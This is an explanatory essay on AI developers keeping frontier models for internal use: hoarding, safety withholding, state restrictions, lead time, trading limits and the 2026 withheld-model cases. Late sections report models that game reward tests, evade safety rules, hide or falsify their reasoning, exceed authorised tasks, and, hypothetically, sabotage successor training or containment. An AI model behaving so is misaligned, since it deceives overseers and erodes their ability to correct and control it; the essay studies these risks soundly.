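# When the first developer of advanced AI keeps it for itself: how long the lead lasts and how the economy adjusts once access spreads

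## What it means to hold advanced AI exclusively

An organisation holds advanced AI exclusively when it alone can use an AI system of a given capability. Economists, philosophers and AI researchers have discussed this possibility since at least 2008, mostly about transformative AI, meaning AI that could change the economy on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. They worry that the first organisation to build such a system might use it privately instead of selling or sharing it.

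Suppose that an AI company finishes training a new model in March, and that the model can do the work of the company's best engineers for a few dollars an hour. The company has sold every earlier model to the public, but it keeps this one for itself. It sets thousands of copies to work designing the next model, and others to trading shares and developing drugs that it will patent, while customers go on paying for last year's model. A rival reaches the same capability in November and puts it on sale. By then, the first company has had eight months of labour that nobody else could hire at any price, and everyone else is only starting the slow process of reorganising their work around it.

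### Models, weights and access

Leading AI companies build general-purpose AI systems, which can write, program, analyse images and do many other tasks. A frontier model is one of the most capable of these at a given time. It contains a very large network of simple calculating units, and what it has learned is stored in its weights, the numbers that set how strongly one unit affects another. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly, using examples. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and that initial training uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The finished weights are data, so anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model.

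Most frontier developers keep their models' weights on servers they control and never give customers a copy. They sell access through a chat page or an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to the model and receive its answers. Customers lose the model as soon as the developer switches it off.

Anyone can download and run the trained parameters of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1. People often call such models "open source", but *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that most releases leave out the training data and the training pipeline. It also notes that a developer can open a closed model at any time, but nobody can reverse the release. A developer that is unsure whether to release therefore has a reason to wait, whatever its motives.

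Internal deployment is a developer's use of an AI system inside its own organisation. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) distinguishes it from development because the system is already doing useful work, though only for the people who built it. The practice is routine. OpenAI had GPT-4 in-house for six months before the public did (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025, *AI Behind Closed Doors*), and Anthropic made substantial internal use of versions of Claude Opus 4.7 before releasing it (Pistillo, 2026, *Internal deployment in the AI Act*). Internal deployment can precede a release or last for a system's whole life. Stix and colleagues think permanent internal use is very likely at Safe Superintelligence, which has announced only one product, a safe superintelligence, and so has no evident plan to sell anything it builds along the way.

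### What exactly is exclusive

Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), treats openness as "a vector with multiple dimensions". Exclusivity also has several dimensions. A developer can be the only one that holds the weights, can use the system, knows how to build it, or knows that it exists. The company that kept its March model had all four kinds of exclusivity at once, which makes them easy to confuse. The organisations in the following cases, also fictitious, have only one kind each.

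A company might guard its model's weights closely but publish a full account of how it trained the model and sell access to anyone who pays. It does not have exclusive possession as defined above, because customers can already use the model and a rival with enough money could rebuild it. The company can still set prices and cut people off. Selling access also lets a rival practise distillation, training its own model on the outputs of the company's model so that it takes on some of the same abilities.

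A developer can hold advanced AI exclusively without keeping anything about it secret. Suppose a research institute publishes its method and gives copies of the weights to three universities. If none of the universities can get enough chips to run the model at a useful scale, only the institute can use it, even though all four organisations have copies.

A developer can release a model's weights for download but keep exclusive knowledge of how to build it by not sharing its data and training methods. Outsiders can then run and adapt the model freely, but they cannot produce its successor. Many open-weight releases look much like this.

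A developer can hold an AI capability exclusively by being the only one who knows it exists. For example, a small laboratory might discover that an old model, whose weights, code and data have long been public, can forecast harvests well enough to trade on if prompted in a particular way. Anyone could use the model this way, but only the laboratory knows that it works. Bostrom observes that being the only holder of an idea can be profitable even briefly, since whoever first learns that a market-moving technology has become feasible can trade on the news.

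An AI system can also be secret from some groups and known to others. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), notes that the Manhattan Project hid the atomic bomb from the US Congress, partly for fear of losing its funding, but failed to hide it from the Soviet Union. A developer might likewise keep a system secret from the public and its own legislature while a foreign intelligence service follows it for months.

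The definition refers to a level of capability, not a particular model. Exclusive possession therefore ends if a competitor trains a different system that does the same things equally well, even if the first developer's weights remain secure.

### Hoarding, safety withholding and state restriction

Developers can end up as sole users of their AI for different reasons. Hoarding means keeping a system exclusive to profit or gain power from using it privately. Safety withholding means keeping it from the public because the developer judges its release dangerous. A state may also impose exclusivity by forbidding a release or limiting who may buy. One way to tell these apart is by what would end the exclusivity. A hoarder sells once selling pays better than private use. A developer that fears misuse releases the system once its safeguards are good enough, or once the likely victims have had time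 to prepare. Under a state restriction, officials decide when to allow sales, and the developer may want to sell sooner.

A developer can have several reasons at once for keeping a model to itself. For example, a company might have a model that is extremely good at finding flaws in software. The company says, correctly, that releasing it would help criminals. Its own engineers also use the model to fix the company's products and speed up its research, and the defence ministry asks the company not to give foreign customers access. Any of these reasons might have been enough alone, so there may be no single "real" reason. It is easier to answer whether the company would still withhold the model if the danger of criminal use went away.

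A developer's reasons for holding a system back are harder to judge in real cases, because the public record often contains little more than dates. OpenAI developed Voice Engine, a voice-generating system, in late 2022 but announced it only in early 2024, as a preview limited to a small group of partners. OpenAI described its approach as cautious, and Stix and colleagues accept that account and commend the company for using the prototype in safety research. The dates alone would be equally consistent with a delay because OpenAI had other products to launch. Some unreleased systems also need no strategic explanation. Meta used TestGen-LLM, a tool that writes software tests, only on its own Instagram and Facebook platforms, and building a tool for one's own code does not obviously deprive others of anything.

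Outsiders have few ways to tell whether a developer is withholding a model because it is dangerous or because keeping it is profitable. When a product is on sale, users complain about it, researchers probe it, journalists write about it and competitors take it apart. None of this happens when a system is used only internally, and Kwon and Casper conclude that governments cannot reliably find out which internal systems exist, what they can do or what companies use them for. How freely a company uses its own model is weak evidence of whether it fears releasing it. Frontier developers often give their researchers "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, because refusals get in the way of research and the users are known employees. The company's stated reason is weak evidence too, since "too dangerous" sounds better than "too profitable" whichever is true. Better evidence would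 be release conditions that the developer published in advance, let outsiders check, and then kept to.

### Lead time and capability gap

How much exclusive possession matters depends on how far behind everyone else is, which can be measured in two easily confused ways. Lead time is the calendar time a rival needs to reach the leader's current capability. The capability gap is the difference between what the leader's and the rival's systems can do on the same day. The faster progress is, the larger the capability gap for a given lead time.

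A common yardstick for AI systems is the length of the software tasks they can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would take. Suppose that this length doubles every *d* months and that the rival follows the leader's path *L* months behind. On any given day the leader's system can then handle tasks 2^(*L*/*d*) times as long as the rival's. Here is what a four-month lead amounts to when the leader's system can manage an eight-hour task:

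| Task length doubles every | Leader's advantage | Rival's system can manage |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 1.12 times | about 7 hours 10 minutes |
| 7 months | 1.49 times | about 5 hours 20 minutes |
| 1 month | 16 times | 30 minutes |

The middle row is close to the measured trend for 2019 to 2025, which Pistillo takes from work by Thomas Kwa and colleagues. The other rows are hypothetical. With a four-month lead in the slow world, customers might barely notice which system they were using. With the same lead in the fast world, the leader's system can take over about a day's work, while the rival's needs fresh instructions every half hour. A system that handles tasks twice as long as its rival can is two years ahead in the slow world and one month ahead in the fast one. Hearing that a rival is only four months behind is therefore not reassuring unless one also knows how fast AI is improving.

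Bengio and colleagues report an estimate that the best closed models are less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones. Such estimates measure how long ago the leaders had the scores that the followers have today. This equals the time followers need to catch up only if they cover the remaining ground as fast as the leaders did, and a follower who can copy may well be quicker. The estimates also compare only models that are already public. Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project essay contains a guess that a frontier capability exists for three to nine months before it is announced. If that is right, the strongest system in the world is usually missing from public rankings. Those months can't simply be added to the published estimate, because followers also hold back unfinished work.

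In slides for a talk, Bostrom (2017) offered rough guesses about how openness affects the lead. The nearest follower might be a couple of years behind the leader if developers share little, a few months behind if they share a great deal, and level with the leader if they share everything.

### Where the idea comes from

In November 2008 the economist Robin Hanson asked his blog readers to imagine a business plan from a company called UberTool. The company would develop a set of tools useful for improving one another. It might sell a few minor patents, but it would keep its main improvements for its own toolmakers until its costs were so low that it could enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. The post opened a long exchange with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, later published as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky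 AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, whose team set out in the 1960s to build computer tools that would help it build better computer tools. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, decades before most people used them. By the early 1970s it had lost most of its funding and dispersed. Hanson argued that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users, so a team that cuts itself off from that community gets fewer of them. Yudkowsky thought the comparison missed the most important factor, which was how quickly a competitor can use its output to improve itself. The mouse did not make Engelbart much better at inventing, but an AI that improves AI might be different. Hanson and Yudkowsky never agreed on how different.

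Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) supplied the usual name, "decisive strategic advantage", for a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world. In *Superintelligence 7*, an online discussion of the relevant chapter hosted by KatjaGrace (2014), the commenter paulfchristiano accepted that a very fast change in capability could produce such a lead, especially if it took the world by surprise. Without such a change, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. Five years later, Kokotajlo argued in AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that a slower transition could also produce such a lead. He was not convinced by the sceptics' case, which he set out in three parts. Sudden technological jumps are rare, one project is unlikely to out-invent the rest of the world combined, and trade, theft and hostile coalitions will keep any frontrunner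 within reach.

By 2025 he was worried about secrecy rather than hoarding. He expected the first developer of artificial general intelligence (AGI) to tell only a few internal teams, its leadership, its security staff and perhaps the White House. He defines AGI as AI that is at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He once believed that openness would feed a dangerous race, but he now thinks rivals will race about as hard as they can anyway. He proposes a compromise in which the public knows what the newest systems can do and outside scientists can study them, while the developer keeps the model weights secure.

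One reader, commenting on *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, questioned what publicity would change. The reader argued that power would go to whoever decides the system's goals, which would be the developer's leadership, or the president if the leadership informed him, whether or not the rest of the country knew. The objection has force because Kokotajlo's compromise ends the secrecy without changing who controls the system. To answer it, he has to argue that people who know about a system early enough can still constrain those who run it, and that depends a good deal on how many months they have.

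## Why a developer might keep its best AI for itself

In March 2026 Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, predicted on social media that the first laboratory to build a superhuman AI "would almost certainly keep it quiet for as long as they could". He argued that trading on financial markets would be the quickest way to make money from such a system, and better than charging for API access (quoted in gentic.news, *Wharton Professor Argues First AGI Would Be Kept Secret*, 2026).

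The post is only a few lines long and skips some steps. Spelled out, the argument for hoarding has three premises:

1. A developer can earn more by using its best system privately than by selling access to it.
2. Selling the system, or even revealing that it exists, would shrink those private earnings.
3. The developer can pay for private use, and keep it quiet, for long enough to collect.

All three conditions have to hold. If private use earns less than selling would, the developer should sell. If selling wouldn't wipe out the private earnings, the developer can sell the system and use it at the same time, as AI companies do with most of their models now. And a developer that runs out of money or can no longer keep the system secret has to stop hoarding it, even if it would rather continue.

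### How much one trader can take out of a market

Trading seems the natural business for an AI that thinks better than everyone else. Trading requires no factory, sales force or regulatory approval of a product. A market price is roughly the combined judgment of everyone trading, so anyone with better judgment can bet against it.

A trader's own orders move the price, which limits how much an AI system can earn by trading. Suppose the system works out that a share selling for $100 is worth $101. Only so many shares are for sale near $100. As the system buys them, other traders notice the demand and raise their asking prices. Once the price reaches $101, the system can no longer profit by buying. Traders call a market deep if large orders don't move the price much.

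A common rule of thumb is that an order of value *Q* moves the price against the buyer by about σ√(*Q*/*V*), where *V* is the value of all trading in that share in a day and σ is the size of a typical daily price move. If the forecast gain is α, the profit is *Q*(α − σ√(*Q*/*V*)), which is largest when the order makes up 4α²/(9σ²) of the day's trading.

If a share has $1 billion of daily trading and typically moves 2% a day, a system that correctly foresees a 1% rise should buy about $111 million worth, and it will make about $370,000. If it buys ten times as much, it will lose about $12 million, because its own buying pushes the price up by more than the 1% it foresaw.

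The largest possible profit works out at (4/27)α³*V*/σ², so doubling the foreseen gain multiplies the profit by eight. Market depth is therefore a severe limit on a trader with slightly better forecasts and a much looser one on a trader with far better forecasts. Here is the same calculation for a whole stock market with $500 billion of trading a day, supposing that the system has a forecast for every share on each of 250 trading days:

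| Foreseen gain, as a share of a typical daily move | Largest yearly profit |
|---|---|
| One quarter | about $6 billion |
| One half | about $46 billion |
| All of it | about $370 billion |

The calculation also assumes that everyone else keeps trading as before. In practice, people who lose every time they deal with a particular buyer start quoting worse prices or leave the market, so the last row is an upper limit that no real trader would reach.

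The best-known real case is the Medallion fund of Renaissance Technologies, an investment firm founded by the mathematician Jim Simons. Gregory Zuckerman's history of the firm, *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019), puts Medallion's average return from 1988 to 2018 at 66% a year before fees, and its total trading profits at more than $100 billion. Reinvested at that rate, $10 billion would grow to about $1.6 trillion in ten years. But Renaissance closed the fund to new investors in 1993, later returned the remaining outsiders' money, and held the fund to around $10 billion by paying out the profits, because a larger fund would have moved prices too much. A 66% return on $10 billion is close to the first row of the table, though the match is partly coincidence, since Medallion trades much more than shares.

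Medallion also supports Mollick on one point. Renaissance found a method that worked, kept it for its own staff and guarded it for decades.

Other firms have made more in a year. LCH Investments, which tracks hedge funds, estimated that Citadel earned its investors $16 billion in 2022, a record at the time. The trading firm Jane Street reported net trading revenue of $20.5 billion for 2024 and passed that figure in the first nine months of 2025. AI companies now take in more than any of these sums by selling access. The Information reported that OpenAI's revenue rose to $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and Fortune (2026) put Anthropic's revenue at an annual rate of $47 billion in May.

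This comparison slightly understates the value of trading, because AI models are expensive to run for customers and a developer keeps only part of its revenue as profit. Trading would also need few of a developer's chips. A developer could trade with its newest model while selling the previous one, so it would give up only the extra revenue from selling the newest model. With forecasts as good as those of the best human firms, trading looks useful as extra income for an AI company but too small to replace its sales. However, Mollick was writing about a superhuman system. If its forecasts were as good as those in the second row, trading could bring in as much as either company now earns from sales.

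To profit reliably from good forecasts, a trader also has to bet the right amount. In a "crystal ball" game run by the investment firm Elm Wealth, players see the next day's newspaper front page before they bet on shares and bonds. Elm Wealth's *Do AIs Make Good Traders?* (2026) reports that Claude and ChatGPT made money at the game but took far too much risk, while Gemini and Grok lost money on average, even though the odds were slightly in their favour. The models' bets were so large that their wealth typically swung by 20% to 40% a day. Elm Wealth calculated that 7.5% to 15% would have been right even for a player as skilled as Claude. An account that loses 40% has to gain 67% to recover. A better system could presumably learn to bet less, so the result is stronger evidence about the models of mid-2026 than about Mollick's superhuman trader.

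### Research, drugs and the customers' own businesses

Among the private uses of AI, AI companies favour AI research. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing power in the first half of 2026. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that most of that went to research and less than a third to serving customers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the same filing as a plan that depends on using AI to improve AI, with a warning that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so.

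A developer can sell a model and still keep its most valuable use for itself. Anthropic released its model Fable in June 2026 with safeguards that stop outsiders from using it for frontier AI development, while its own researchers used Fable and a stronger unreleased model for that work. Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power* describes profit as the most obvious motive for such a restriction, since competitors could use the model to catch up, but reports that Anthropic's stated reason was national security.

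However, faster research earns money only once somebody uses the resulting model to trade, sells it or makes something with it. Faster research is therefore a reason to delay selling by a generation or two, but the developer eventually needs another way to earn money.

A developer might keep its best AI for itself to develop drugs. A patent lasts 20 years from filing, so a company that used an eight-month lead to design new molecules could earn money from them long after its rivals caught up. But testing a drug in patients takes years and most candidates fail, so the lead would normally end before the first sale. Once the patents are filed, the company also has little reason to keep the AI secret to protect those drugs, because a rival with the same model still can't sell them. Transformer reports that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, has spun off its AI drug discovery business, Anew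 Labs, while keeping most of the control.

A developer could also compete with its own customers, as UberTool planned to do in Hanson's thought experiment. Chicago school economists writing about monopolies gave a reason to doubt that this is usually profitable. Suppose a law firm would earn an extra $10 million a year by using the developer's model. The developer can charge nearly $10 million for access, without hiring a lawyer or finding a client. It gains by opening its own law firm only if it would do the work better than its customers, or if it can't charge them what the model is worth to them.

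A developer often can't charge customers all that its model is worth to them, because it rarely knows how much each one gains and rivals with nearly as good a model keep prices down. Software is the clearest example so far of a developer entering its customers' market. Anthropic sells its own programming tool, Claude Code, which PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) credits with 54% of enterprise coding and at least $2.5 billion in annual recurring revenue. Anthropic won that position while also selling model access to companies that make competing tools.

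### Who profits from an invention

David Teece's 1986 economics paper *Profiting from Technological Innovation* gives two main reasons why other companies, rather than the inventor, often profit from an invention. Some inventions are easy to copy because neither patents nor secrecy protect them well. And most inventions are worth little without complementary assets such as factories, distributors and service staff, which other companies may own. Teece's examples include the British company EMI, which brought the CT scanner to market in the early 1970s. By the end of the decade it had lost the lead to American companies, including General Electric, that already knew how to sell and service hospital equipment.

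Teece's two conditions give an AI developer opposing incentives. If rivals can easily copy a model once it is on sale, the developer has a reason to keep it. But if other people own the hospitals, factories and customer relationships that make the model useful, the developer needs to sell it to them or partner with them. A rich AI company already has almost everything it needs for trading, which may be why Mollick's example is so persuasive. It also has the chips and staff for AI research. In most of the economy, though, it would need assets that others own.

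Models on sale may be getting harder for rivals to copy. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) describes covert campaigns, often run through networks of fraudulent accounts, that copy a model's abilities for a fraction of the original cost and time. It also reports that new defences have cut the data these campaigns collect by around 90% to 99%. This evidence is early and comes from the company that built the defences. The copied ability may also fall by less than the data does, since a copier may collect the most useful examples first. But if the defences hold, a developer can sell access and still keep much of its lead, which weakens the premise that selling access reduces what it can earn from using the model privately. The premise would remain strong for trading, where customers could use the model to make the same bets without copying it.

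Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued in 2025 that AI will create most of its value by doing ordinary work throughout the economy, which a single developer cannot easily reach. Their essay for the research organisation Epoch AI, *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, attributes only about a fifth of the growth in American labour productivity since 1988 to R&D spending, and about half to investment in equipment and other capital. They also doubt that AI could automate research fully while remaining unable to do most other jobs.

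If they are right, a developer that keeps its system to itself gives up the biggest market. But their argument is about the value to society as a whole, and a developer cares about its own share. Suppose broad automation is worth $1 trillion a year and private trading could earn the developer $15 billion. The developer does better by selling access if it can collect more than 1.5% of the trillion. If several rivals offer nearly the same model, it may not collect even that much, because competition passes most of the gain on to customers.

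### Why releasing a model may become less attractive

In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) expects leading developers to stop releasing anything close to their best models, even if they never trade stocks. He argues that as AI systems take over more of the research that produces better AI, whichever laboratory is ahead will lose more and gain less by releasing its newest model.

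Releasing a model takes effort away from research. The developer has to build filters against misuse, design the product, arrange secure hosting with cloud companies and deal with lawyers and the press. It also has to train the model for tasks that customers want and its own researchers don't, such as making slides. A delay of a few weeks to research matters more when progress is faster. Releasing models also carries political risk. Patel thinks AI may begin to automate some office jobs from start to finish within a year or two. If every release then threatens another group of workers, governments and the public may turn against the companies, whereas research done in private provokes less reaction.

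Releasing a model becomes less worthwhile as today's sales become small beside what a company could earn by reaching superintelligence first. AdamYedidia (2026), in *Dwarkesh on public model release*, highlights Patel's evidence for this, which comes from a leaked investment fund letter. The letter estimates that Anthropic itself accounts for about a third of all use of its Claude models, up from less than a tenth in the first half of the year, and that more than 70% of the company's computing power goes to training, experiments and its own use of Claude. The second estimate fits the figures in Anthropic's filing. Patel concludes that developers will eventually be able to continue their research without serving customers. He would therefore bar them from using any model to build a successor until that model has been publicly available for at least 90 days.

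Patel's political argument is stronger than his argument about the work a release takes. AI systems that can do AI research can probably also write filters, test products and draft legal documents, so releases may take less effort as the models improve. But secrecy also carries a political risk, since a government that discovers a powerful hidden system may react more harshly than it would have to a public one. Patel's conclusion also depends on a company being able to pay for its research without revenue from customers.

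### What pushes a developer to sell

OpenAI could not do that today. Its operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 was about $10.9 billion, more than its revenue, according to GameBusiness.jp's *OpenAI、四半期売上高が初の100億ドル突破、年換算500億ドルに。企業向けAIが牽引* (2026).

Anthropic is better placed. Mowshowitz calculates that it has raised $141 billion and has $131 billion left. But Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts its spending on computing at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter. With no revenue and no salaries to pay, the cash would last a little over three years at a steady $40 billion a year, or about 15 months if spending keeps growing fourfold each year.

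Investors might cover the revenue a developer loses by keeping its AI for itself. *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (Hutcheson, 2026) uses Anthropic's expansion to argue that a shortage of finance is unlikely to be the first limit on the growth of computing power. But Anthropic can show investors fast-growing sales, while a company that had given up its customers would have to raise money for technology it was keeping secret. The need for revenue is therefore a strong reason to keep selling some AI, but a weaker reason to sell the newest model if customers will still pay for the previous one.

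Selling shares to the public makes secrecy harder. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed publicly in October, is a step towards a US stock market listing. Listed companies publish accounts every quarter, where billions of dollars in trading profits would be hard to miss. They do not have to describe every unreleased product, so the accounts might show the profits without disclosing the model that earned them. Transformer reported in June that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told staff that the faster AI might begin to improve itself, the more advantageous it could be to delay a listing.

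Kwon and Casper note that California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to give the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use, and protects certain employees who report dangers. But the summaries are confidential, and nobody independent checks them.

A developer may find its employees harder to control than its regulators. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an article on the news site Axios, draws on conversations with more than two dozen people about unreleased systems. The public learns from leaks like these that a strong model exists and that staff are worried about it. Rivals still don't get the weights or the training method, so leaks end a system's secrecy sooner than its exclusivity.

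A developer that holds back its best model may also lose customers to rivals and fail to win them back when the model goes on sale. PitchBook estimates that a lead on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models, has a half-life of six to 12 months, while the difficulty of switching suppliers lasts longer.

### A leader and a follower

A small example shows how these pressures depend on the length of the lead. Developer A has just finished a new model, and developer B will match it in *L* months. The amounts are invented and count only what the new model adds to each company's income:

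- While A is alone, it can earn $3 billion a month by selling the model. Private use earns $5 billion a month, but only after two months of preparation.
- Once both are selling, they share the $3 billion. Whoever sold first gets $2 billion, because customers have built their work around its model, and the other gets $1 billion.
- This division lasts 12 months, until a new generation of models replaces both.

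B will sell as soon as it can. If both companies kept quiet and traded, they would compete for the same mispriced shares and might make only $1 billion a month each, less than B gets by being the first to sell.

If A sells immediately, it earns 3*L* + 24 billion dollars in total. If it withholds the model until B arrives, it earns 5(*L* − 2) + 12 billion dollars, provided the lead is at least two months.

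| Lead | A sells at once | A withholds |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | $33 billion | $17 billion |
| 6 months | $42 billion | $32 billion |
| 11 months | $57 billion | $57 billion |
| 18 months | $78 billion | $92 billion |

Withholding pays only if the lead is longer than 11 months. Each month of private use brings A $2 billion more than selling would, but A first has to recover $22 billion: $10 billion for the two months of preparation and $12 billion for the customers it loses to B. If limited market depth held private earnings down to $3 billion a month, A would never recover the $22 billion, however long its lead.

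If selling lets B learn from A's model through distillation and catch up in half the time, A earns less from selling, and withholding pays after about nine months instead of 11. Good defences against distillation would move the threshold back towards 11 months.

The result depends even more on whether A can foresee B's release. If A could, and put its own model on sale just in time to keep the first seller's share, it would avoid the $12 billion loss. Withholding would then be profitable with any lead longer than about five months.

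## Models withheld in 2026 and the dispute over releasing them

In the main cases of 2026, developers withheld a model for safety reasons or because a government told them to. None announced that it was keeping a model to profit from private use. The cases differ considerably in who kept access and what ended the restriction.

### The year's cases

In April Anthropic restricted its new model Claude Mythos Preview, citing a leap in its ability to hack. Selected organisations could use it to secure their own software through Project Glasswing. About two months later, on June 9, Anthropic put a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, on general sale, with safeguards that send some requests to a weaker model. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the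 trend, but no clear practical gain in finding them. The danger was therefore at least partly real, and Anthropic released a model of this class once it had safeguards, as one would expect if it had withheld Mythos for safety. For those two months, Anthropic and its chosen partners also had a tool that their competitors lacked.

Three days after the Fable launch, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI* describes the security concerns behind the order as undefined. Lawfare (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, reports that the department used export controls and that Anthropic withdrew the models until July 1. A company selling over the internet cannot easily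 check each customer's citizenship, which may be why Americans also lost access. The government kept the models off the market for those 19 days, although Anthropic wanted to sell them. Lawfare also reports that OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

In September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards for alignment, meaning how reliably a model does what its developers intend (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI's concern was the model's own behaviour, whereas Anthropic had worried about what other people would do with Mythos Preview. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra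 in November.

OpenAI and Anthropic published results from their mathematical models without releasing the models themselves. On October 6 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Mills reports that one of Anthropic's mathematicians used an unreleased "research" version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years. Anyone can now use these theorems, but only the developers and a few outsiders can give the models new problems. *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (The Quantum Insider, 2026) describes how a start-up, Physical Superintelligence, used a non-public Anthropic model to prove another long-open conjecture in November. The companies had still not released their strongest models in late November, and Mills's sources say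 they were struggling to make them safe enough.

The latest restriction became public on November 30, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the passage announcing it. Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves its misuse classifiers, the AI systems that screen requests and answers for signs of dangerous use. It also delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model while it did more testing and strengthened its monitoring. The internal delay is unusual because it restricted the company's own staff as well as its customers.

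News coverage often confused these two measures with a third, Anthropic's decision to postpone pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. That delay doesn't withhold anything yet, since the model does not exist. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

A reader commenting on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether Anthropic had finished one round of pretraining and would spend the time on later stages of training, as it would have anyway. Another replied that somebody would probably blow the whistle on a fake pause. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and is moving more than 100 others. This is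 better evidence that the company is serious, because those people would otherwise be making its models more capable.

Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day it announced the delay. One day's trading is thin evidence of what investors think, but a listed company can evidently announce a delay without its share price falling.

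### What outsiders know about unreleased models

The restrictions might become permanent. Mills reported in Axios on November 24 that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI, and AI researchers elsewhere, were debating whether the companies should stop releasing future frontier models and use them only internally. Some wanted to stop training new models. Axios spoke to more than two dozen people, who said that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest systems.

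The sources gave two technical reasons. Developers train models partly by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models are better at cheating to earn the reward, which can include getting round safety rules. Developers have also relied on reading the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, but the sources said the most advanced internal models sometimes hide that reasoning or write a misleading version. Some insiders think these problems can be fixed, but others aren't convinced.

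OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and added that the company might slow down or hold back even to its own detriment. Neither reply rules out internal-only use, though Anthropic rejects the main safety argument for it. Mills reports that unreleased models were behind some of the industry's most shocking incidents, including a hack of the AI platform Hugging Face, so a model can do damage outside the company that built it without being released.

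People who talk to a reporter about danger are probably more worried than their average colleague. They are also among the few who have worked near these systems. The article is therefore good evidence that the debate is happening, but not of how many employees take each side.

It also cannot show how far ahead the internal models are. Mills's sources call them far more powerful than the public ones but give no measurement. The best available figure comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Its report on February and March 2026, cited by Pistillo, put the best internal models about two months ahead of the best public ones on average. That is less than Kokotajlo's guess of three to nine months between a capability's first appearance and its announcement. However, METR's figure is older than every case above, and one company could have a much longer lead than the average.

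The capability gap can grow even if the lead stays at two months. Ortutay reports that METR later examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI. Suppose the length of task a model can handle used to double every seven months and now doubles every three and a half. A model two months ahead could then handle tasks 1.49 times as long as the public model can, up from 1.22 times.

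The mathematical results are direct evidence of what the unreleased models can do, but only at their best. Mowshowitz, in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), reports that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, and that it made progress on roughly 9% of them, a very high rate for open problems. Mathematicians can check the successes and discard the failures, but a company that lets a model run its servers or place its trades also has to deal with the consequences of its failures. Outsiders cannot tell from the proofs how well the same model would do that work, how many copies the developer runs, or what it uses them for.

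### Patel's case for releasing what developers use

Patel's argument for requiring 90 days of public use before a model helps build its successor runs roughly as follows:

1. Letting an AI system build its successor is more dangerous than letting the public use it.
2. The problems a developer must solve before releasing a model are among those it must solve before trusting the model to build its successor.
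3. So a model that is too unsafe for the public is too unsafe to build its successor.
4. Without a rule, leading developers will stop releasing anything close to the models they use for research.
5. Public use would help developers correct a model's faults, alert governments and citizens to what is coming, and make it harder for one company to concentrate power in secret.
6. So a developer should have to release a model before using it for this purpose.

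Patel supports the first premise by describing how an untrustworthy model inside a data centre could corrupt the training data for later models or leave weaknesses in the software meant to contain them. The next model would then be more capable and harder to control. He compares the developer to someone who thinks a dog is too dangerous for the park and leaves it at home with a baby.

The third step shows only that a model fit for AI research is also fit for the public. A cautious developer could meet the standard for public release and still keep the model. Patel needs the fourth and fifth premises to conclude that the developer should have to release it.

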